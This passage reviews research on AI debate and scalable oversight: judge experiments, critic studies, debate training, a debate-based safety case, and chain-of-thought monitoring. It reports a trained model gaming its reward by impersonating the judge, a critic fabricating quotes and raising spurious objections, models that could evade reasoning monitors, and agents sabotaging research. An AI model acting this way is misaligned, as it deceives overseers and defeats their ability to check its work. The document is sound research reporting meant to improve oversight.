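score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge gave to the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds the judge asked for. A judge who ends up 90% sure of the right answer after two extra rounds scores about −0.25, and one who says 50% at once scores −1. The average was −0.89 for debates between people and −1.24 for human consultancies. Judges in consultancy were right 74% of the time, but by this measure they would have done better to declare themselves undecided at the start, because long sessions and confident mistakes both cost them points.

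When GPT-4 did the arguing, debate was no better than consultancy, partly because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. In consultancy, judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one. It also repeated quotes and seldom engaged with its opponent's arguments. Consultancy looks safe when the consultant is bad at deception, so experiments of this kind need participants who are good at it, as Irving and Askell had warned in 2019.

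Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive by having the model write up to 16 versions of each argument and using another model to pick the one most likely to convince a judge. They then gave each debater two chess-style ratings, one for debates where it defended the right answer and one for debates where it defended the wrong one. The difference between the two ratings measures the advantage of defending the right answer, much like the safety margin Irving had wanted to measure.

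The advantage was positive and grew as debaters became more persuasive, which made judges more accurate. In consultancy, the same kind of optimization made judges less accurate, because it increased consultants' persuasiveness most when they were arguing for wrong answers. This is some of the best evidence for the 2018 paper's central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, though only for questions of this type. Choosing among 16 arguments also puts much less pressure on the judge than training does.

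Judges were good at recognizing when a debate had left them unsure. Discarding judgments made with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of those. Letting judges question the debaters did not improve accuracy, although Reflection-Humans had suggested in 2019 that it might be necessary.

Both studies depend heavily on verified quotes. Without them, the liar could make up a different story and the judge could not tell. The models had also been through training that favours honesty, so a model that was trying to deceive the judge might have lied more skilfully.

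### When the judge can see everything

These studies mainly test whether two opponents can select evidence from a document the judge cannot see. Hiding the text makes debate look especially useful. The judge starts with almost no information, so every genuine quote helps, and a dishonest debater cannot easily leave out the decisive passage when the opponent has read it too. But a person overseeing a superhuman system may have all the relevant documents and still not understand them.

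In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic, science questions and questions about images. They hid an article from the judge in three of the tasks and hid nothing in the other six. Gemini Pro 1.5 debated, and the judge was either the same model or one of three weaker ones.

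Debate gave more accurate judgments than consultancy on every task. On tasks with an article hidden from the judge, it also beat the harder baseline of a judge answering alone, except with the weakest judge. Judges were more accurate still when they could read the article themselves.

On text questions with nothing hidden, the results depended on the judge:

- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better without the debate.
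- GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with the debate.
- Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no statistically significant difference.
- Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself, did worse with the debate.

The second and third cases are closest to the situation debate is meant for, and in them debate helped only a little or not at all. The debaters have no passage hidden from the judge that they could reveal, so they can help only by explaining their reasoning, and the judge must be able to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Kenton and colleagues also suspected that the judges' training had prepared them to answer questions but not to evaluate debates.

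Debate had a clearer advantage when the stronger model chose its own answer, as it would in training. Without an opponent, the judge was equally convinced by the model's right and wrong answers. Adding an opponent helped the judge catch many more of the wrong answers, but the judge also rejected more of the right ones. Catching wrong answers matters in training because a judge who approves of a model's sincere mistakes will reinforce them.

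Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the conditions under which debate helps a judge who can see everything. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic, which was a copy of it, could agree or disagree. The judge then decided whether the solution was right. The researchers scored judges by averaging how well they identified right solutions and how well they identified wrong ones, so a judge who approved everything would score badly. They compared debate with a version in which the proposer argued alone:

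| Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | −0.2 points |

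The critic did not help in the last pair, even though the gap in problem-solving ability was wider there than in the first. The first three pairs differed from the other two in that the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, judges tended to summarize the disagreement, treating the critic's claims as testimony, and checked the solution less often than they had without a critic.

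Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions they rejected changed little. A single criticism produced almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement. Because they had only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues treat their condition as a hypothesis. Still, it suggests a check that takes few resources and that developers could make before relying on a critic.

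The lack of benefit from longer debates fits poorly with the original theory, in which each round narrows a dispute until the judge can settle it. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant difference between one round and three. But unlike the rules of 2018 and 2019, these experiments did not require debaters to commit to a progressively smaller disagreement, so the results are better evidence about free discussion than about recursive debate.

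### Judges who start with a wrong belief

The judges of the science-fiction debates had no prior opinions about the stories, but Irving and colleagues had worried in 2018 about judges who do have opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), researchers recruited people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 and asked them to assess factual claims about it. Debate increased their accuracy by 6.9% overall, while consultancy reduced it by 1.3%.

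*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technical developments. About half started with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a narrower question, such as whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for these aircraft or only supported exploratory research.

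Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debates to 57.6% afterwards. With a consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Debate therefore helped people who were often wrong initially, but left them only modestly more accurate than random guessing. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, but their evidence is weak because the rise from 50.6% to 58.4% was not statistically significant.

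The 2018 debate paper had suggested using several judges. Here, groups that used weighted voting improved from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among judges could be less safe, because in groups of similar model judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer switched to the right one.

Single model judges had mixed results too. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall was not quite statistically significant. In the earlier COVID-19 study, the model judges, which imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs, reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for people. Experiments with model judges are cheap, but these conflicting results make them a doubtful substitute for experiments with people.

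### Training models to debate

None of these experiments tested the main idea, that rewarding models for winning debates would make them more truthful. In an early attempt published by Anthropic in 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan reported promising results from training debaters with reinforcement learning on the same science-fiction questions.

Google DeepMind went further in August 2026. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on difficult mathematics problems. They knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress. The reward came from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose own training had stopped:

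1. One copy of the model in training, Alice, writes a solution.
2. Another copy, Bob, reads it and writes a criticism.
3. The judge reads both and decides eight times, independently, whether Alice's answer is right.
4. Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's reward is the rest. If six of the eight favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

Without Bob, Alice soon learned to fool the judge by inserting text that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained such text. Her reward rose while her accuracy fell, as in OpenAI's over-optimized summaries of 2020. With Bob, the judge remained reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

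That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob. Training on the right answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the extra two points because, on a task with no answer key, developers would not know when to stop training.

Debate also overcame a mild form of misbehaviour. When the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers, she did so at first, but during training she learned to ignore the instruction because right answers won more often. This also happened without Bob, and an instruction is far easier to train away than a goal the model has learned, so the result provides little evidence about inner alignment.

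Bob's behaviour was less encouraging. In early trials he won almost every debate by writing very long criticisms, which the judge tended to believe. The researchers had to limit him to between 50 and 150 words, which also kept him from explaining subtle errors. Even then, he quibbled about the wording of problems. Telling him to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because he got more reward for attacking them.

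With a weakened judge, Bob invented quotes and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question. When Alice could reply, she regained much of her accuracy, though she too resorted to capital letters and accusations. The experiment therefore shows that an adversary can keep a solver accurate, but not that debate makes both participants honest. Kenton and colleagues think debaters built on current models will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

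The Anthropic and Google DeepMind results come from research experiments and don't show how either company trains its products. Amplification has influenced this work less than debate has. Models help people or weaker models judge, as Christiano proposed, but they usually provide a single criticism or a short exchange instead of a tree of subquestions.

### A safety case built on debate

Irving's new institute worked on what else would have to be true before anyone could rely on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) imagines a company that uses an AI agent for its own AI research and wants assurance that the agent will not sabotage the work. The company trains the agent with debate and continues the training while the agent is in use. Its argument has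 four parts:

- The agent has become good at debating.
- Being good at debating means that it is mostly honest.
- It will not become much less honest in use.
- The setting can tolerate some errors.

The last part limits the sketch to what Christiano called low-stakes alignment, where a few bad actions cannot cause a disaster by themselves, though the sketch also discusses extending the argument to high-stakes cases.

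The second part carries over the central claim from 2018. According to the sketch, it is still unclear whether debate works when debaters have limited computing power. The argument also needs a solution to obfuscated arguments, and assurance that training explores enough strategies to find the honest one. Google DeepMind's experiment is also relevant to this part, because Bob became good at winning without becoming honest, so skill at debate was not good evidence of honesty under those rules.

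Another criticism, made in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), is that research on alignment safety cases has drifted away from the practice of industries where failures can kill people. Engineers there use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, while the AI versions mostly justify a finished system at deployment. By this standard, a debate safety case would have to start with what could go wrong in a particular use and use that to shape the design.

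### What developers rely on now

For tasks that a program cannot check, such as creative writing or designing experiments, developers now rely largely on expert labels and ratings by other models, according to Elasky and colleagues. Training on model ratings is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Anthropic's 2022 paper "Constitutional AI", which Askell co-wrote, described an influential early version in which a model judges answers by written principles. This method reduces the cost of human feedback, one of the two problems that "scalable oversight" has referred to. But the rating model can be wrong or easy to fool, as Alice showed, and it has no opponent to point this out.

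Developers also monitor a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. A monitor, usually another model, searches this text for signs of cheating or deception. The judge in a debate saw only Alice and Bob's final statements, not their written reasoning, which was private. Monitoring gives partial access to the malicious thoughts that Irving had wanted debaters to point to, without decoding the network, but only if the model writes them down legibly.

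Monitoring models' chains of thought has recently become less dependable. The model card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning compared with earlier models. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI says that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, and found it less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. The company still describes keeping chains of thought monitorable as a core research goal.

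Part of the concern is about Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so a model can do more of its work without writing it down. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed less by Astra itself than by the possibility that other companies might take the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.
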